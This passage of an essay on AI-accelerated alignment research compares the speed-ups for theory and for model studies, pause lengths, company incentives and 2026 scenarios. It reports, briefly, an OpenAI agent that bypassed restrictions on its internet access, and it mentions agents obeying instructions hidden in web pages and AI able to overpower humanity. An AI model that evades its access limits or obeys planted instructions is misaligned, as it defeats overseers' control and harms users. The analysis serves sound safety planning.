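Dickens doubts that companies would give alignment enough of the new labour. He points out that they already employ many human-level researchers, most of whom work on capabilities, and he expects them to divide up AI researchers the same way. The first company to build human-level AI would have a rival at most a few months behind, so it would feel it had to keep advancing.

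Companies might argue that they will be more careful once their systems are nearly dangerous. Dickens replies that companies that intend this should prove it by putting safety first now. Anthropic provided some evidence for his view when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

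Greenblatt thought that keeping 5% of a company's resources on alignment might be enough, because the AI researchers doing that work would become more capable as the problem got harder. Dickens agreed that 5% could be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be.

The size of the share would matter more for some kinds of work than for others. By the corrected version of Finnveden's calculation, 5% of the workforce would be 2,300 researchers, almost four times the number of people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks in 2025. Theorists would have little use for more researchers. But with 5% of a company's chips, a team that trains large models could wait a long time to run its experiments. If Dickens is right about how companies will behave, large-model studies would therefore suffer most, and they are already the furthest behind.

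Some alignment work also helps companies sell their products. Customers won't trust an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, so developers have a commercial reason to fix that. The incentive is weaker for failures that would appear only in much more capable systems.

### What a lead or a pause would buy

Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gives a wider range in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. He thinks a period of three months to three years might largely decide whether AI turns out to be the best or the worst technology people have built.

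Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguishes plans by how much political support they need and how much time they would provide for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government secures the time. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead and may have to hand over to AI in a hurry. The table below shows how many years of work at today's pace each period would allow at s = 30.

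| Period | Length | Theory | Studies on small models | Studies that train large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 2 to 9 months | 2 to 9 years | 0.5 to 2.3 years | 0.2 to 1.1 years |
| Critical period | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 years | 1.5 to 3.1 years | 0.7 to 1.4 years |
| Plan B | 1 to 3 years | 12 to 37 years | 3.1 to 9.3 years | 1.4 to 4.2 years |
| Plan A | 10 years | 122 years | 31 years | 14 years |

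Most theoretical alignment work could plausibly happen in the critical period, which would fit up to 12 years of work at today's pace. By comparison, OpenAI introduced its first GPT model only eight years ago. It is doubtful that most large-model studies will happen in the critical period, since they would gain only 1.4 years even in its longest version. Companies could run more of these studies at once only by giving them more chips.

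Pausing capabilities research could let alignment research catch up. Suppose developers pause just before building the dangerous system, until alignment research has made the three years of progress it would have made without AI researchers. If capabilities research had been going three times as fast, large-model studies would need a pause of about 14 months. They would need about 8 months if capabilities research had gone twice as fast, and 22 months if it had gone ten times as fast. In the tenfold case, small-model studies would need 8 months, and theory would need no pause in any of these cases.

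A pause in capabilities research would also free chips. With the shares in Gan's reference case, safety research could then have eleven times as much compute. If the extra chips halved the waiting in the large-model study, its speed-up during the pause would rise from 1.4 to 2.8, and the 14-month pause would shrink to 7 months. Some waiting would remain however many chips the team had.

In an essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith describes one feedback loop in which AI makes AI more capable and another in which AI helps people make AI safe. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If developers can hold back for only a limited time, he sees a case for doing so in a "sweet spot", where AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity given the precautions in place.

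In the invented projects, a one-year pause before fast researchers exist gives every kind of alignment work one year of progress. The same pause with fast researchers gives theory 12 years of progress but large-model studies only 1.4. This suggests that waiting to pause until fast researchers exist is much more valuable if theory is what alignment lacks.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the case for waiting decisive. An early pause might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating. People may also reasonably doubt a developer who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment. The sweet spot may not exist, or capabilities may pass through it too fast for anyone to use it.

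Paul Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that delaying uncontrollable AI would probably give people months or years, not decades, and that a four-year delay is less likely than not. People would spend much of their attention during that time on immediate threats. AI systems might still do poor conceptual research, and would have trouble dividing up the work to finish it in a short calendar time. People might also need a long time to understand unfamiliar AI solutions well enough to trust them. He expects the extra time to help, but not so much that preparation stops mattering.

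### What scenarios predict

The best-known scenario with numbers is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In it, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress twice as fast by the end of 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. By March the company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders thinking at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times faster because experiments and other bottlenecks hold it back. By September, AI systems that think about 50 times faster than people speed up progress 50 times. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that automated AI research causes the scenario's intelligence explosion.

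At the March pace, alignment theory would still go three times faster than capabilities, but small-model studies would advance only about three-quarters of a year for each year of capabilities progress. At the September pace, all three kinds of alignment work, including theory, would fall behind. These comparisons assume that alignment teams have researchers as fast as those working on capabilities.

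Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates imply that companies will automate coding around May 2028, over a year later than in the scenario. The scenario was more accurate about 2026. METR's November estimate implies that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster than a year earlier, not far below the scenario's doubling. But METR measured the improvement of whole models, and Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the starting year.

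Under Chan and colleagues' formula, with their central values, capabilities research would overtake the pace of the hypothetical large-model study after about five or six months, the small-model study after about 13 months, and the theory project after about 17 months. Alignment research might therefore appear to be ahead at first. The formula leaves out compute shortages, which would delay all three dates.

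*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of progress in technology as a whole within a few years. If "a few years" means five, progress would be 20 times faster. If AI capabilities also advanced at that rate, even the theory project would complete only about 0.6 years of work for each year of capabilities progress.

### Calls and pauses in 2026

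In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others published a new scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. They want to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions and spend a cautious decade solving alignment, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo says in the same interview that alignment is probably solvable with enough time. Plan A is a recommendation, which *Introducing Plan A* calls "a wish list", and not a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2040.

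Actual pauses have been much shorter. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI said in August it had paused some of its training for two weeks. If fast humanlike researchers had existed and spent those two weeks on alignment, they could have done almost six months of theory, six weeks of small-model studies and less than three weeks of large-model studies.

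In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company said it would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. That condition concerns containing current agents, and a company could meet it without solving alignment for stronger ones.

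Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace frontier development, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. By the end of the month, the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* showed that the US president was far from a Plan A agreement. Without one, a company that pauses alone has only the time that its lead over its rivals gives it.

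### Work that would help later

The speed-ups also suggest that, before fast researchers arrive, alignment teams should begin with the experiments that involve the most waiting, provided the results will still apply to later models. A year of large-model studies now would save about eight and a half months later, because fast researchers would need that long to do the same work. A year of small-model studies would save about four months, and a year of theory one month. Trials that follow people over weeks or months would save nearly all of the time they take.

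Hobbhahn adds some work that more thinking would hardly shorten. Improving physical security or changing a company's habits can take months or years.

His other proposals would make AI researchers more useful as soon as they appeared:

- *Metrics.* People should build measures of progress that are hard to game, so that they can choose between thousands of proposals without studying each one in depth.
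- *Research proposals.* Researchers should write down well-defined projects for AI systems to carry out, especially projects that divide easily.
- *Pipelines.* A team can prepare a whole procedure, such as testing whether a new model is safe to use as a monitor of other models, and run it on the day the model is ready.
- *Methods that scale with compute.* Hobbhahn asks which safety method a company could spend $1 billion of compute on and reliably become safer.

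Pipelines shorten the wait between a new model and its first use in safety work, and good metrics make checking faster. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants the preparation because a head start of a few months would let each model help make the next one safer.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* explains why the value of today's alignment research is disputed. In the additive model, the total is the sum of human and AI work. If people did ten units of work and AI did 1,000, doubling the human work would raise the total by only 1%. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so a human team that understands a problem twice as well gets twice as much from the same AI. Fast humanlike researchers could direct themselves, so they would fit the additive model better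 than today's agents do. People would still have to understand the results well enough to rely on them.

A reply to that post recommends working in advance on safe ways to supervise AI, on problems that AI will be slow to help with, and on problems that a few years of effort could make easier for AI to solve. It puts the theoretical work of Christiano's Alignment Research Center in the last group. Christiano's team wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks well enough to predict how they will act in new situations, and hopes to find such explanations automatically, as training finds the networks themselves. If that worked, computers could search for solutions that now depend on theorists' insight.

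Christiano puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious version of this goal in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, his team may well find out within 6 to 12 months. He argues for doing the theory now because he thinks the AI systems of 2026 resemble the ones he described in 2016, and he expects the change between now and broadly superhuman AI to be no larger. A year of his team's theory would save about a month if fast humanlike researchers arrive in time, but could save most of a year if the only AI researchers available do poor conceptual work.
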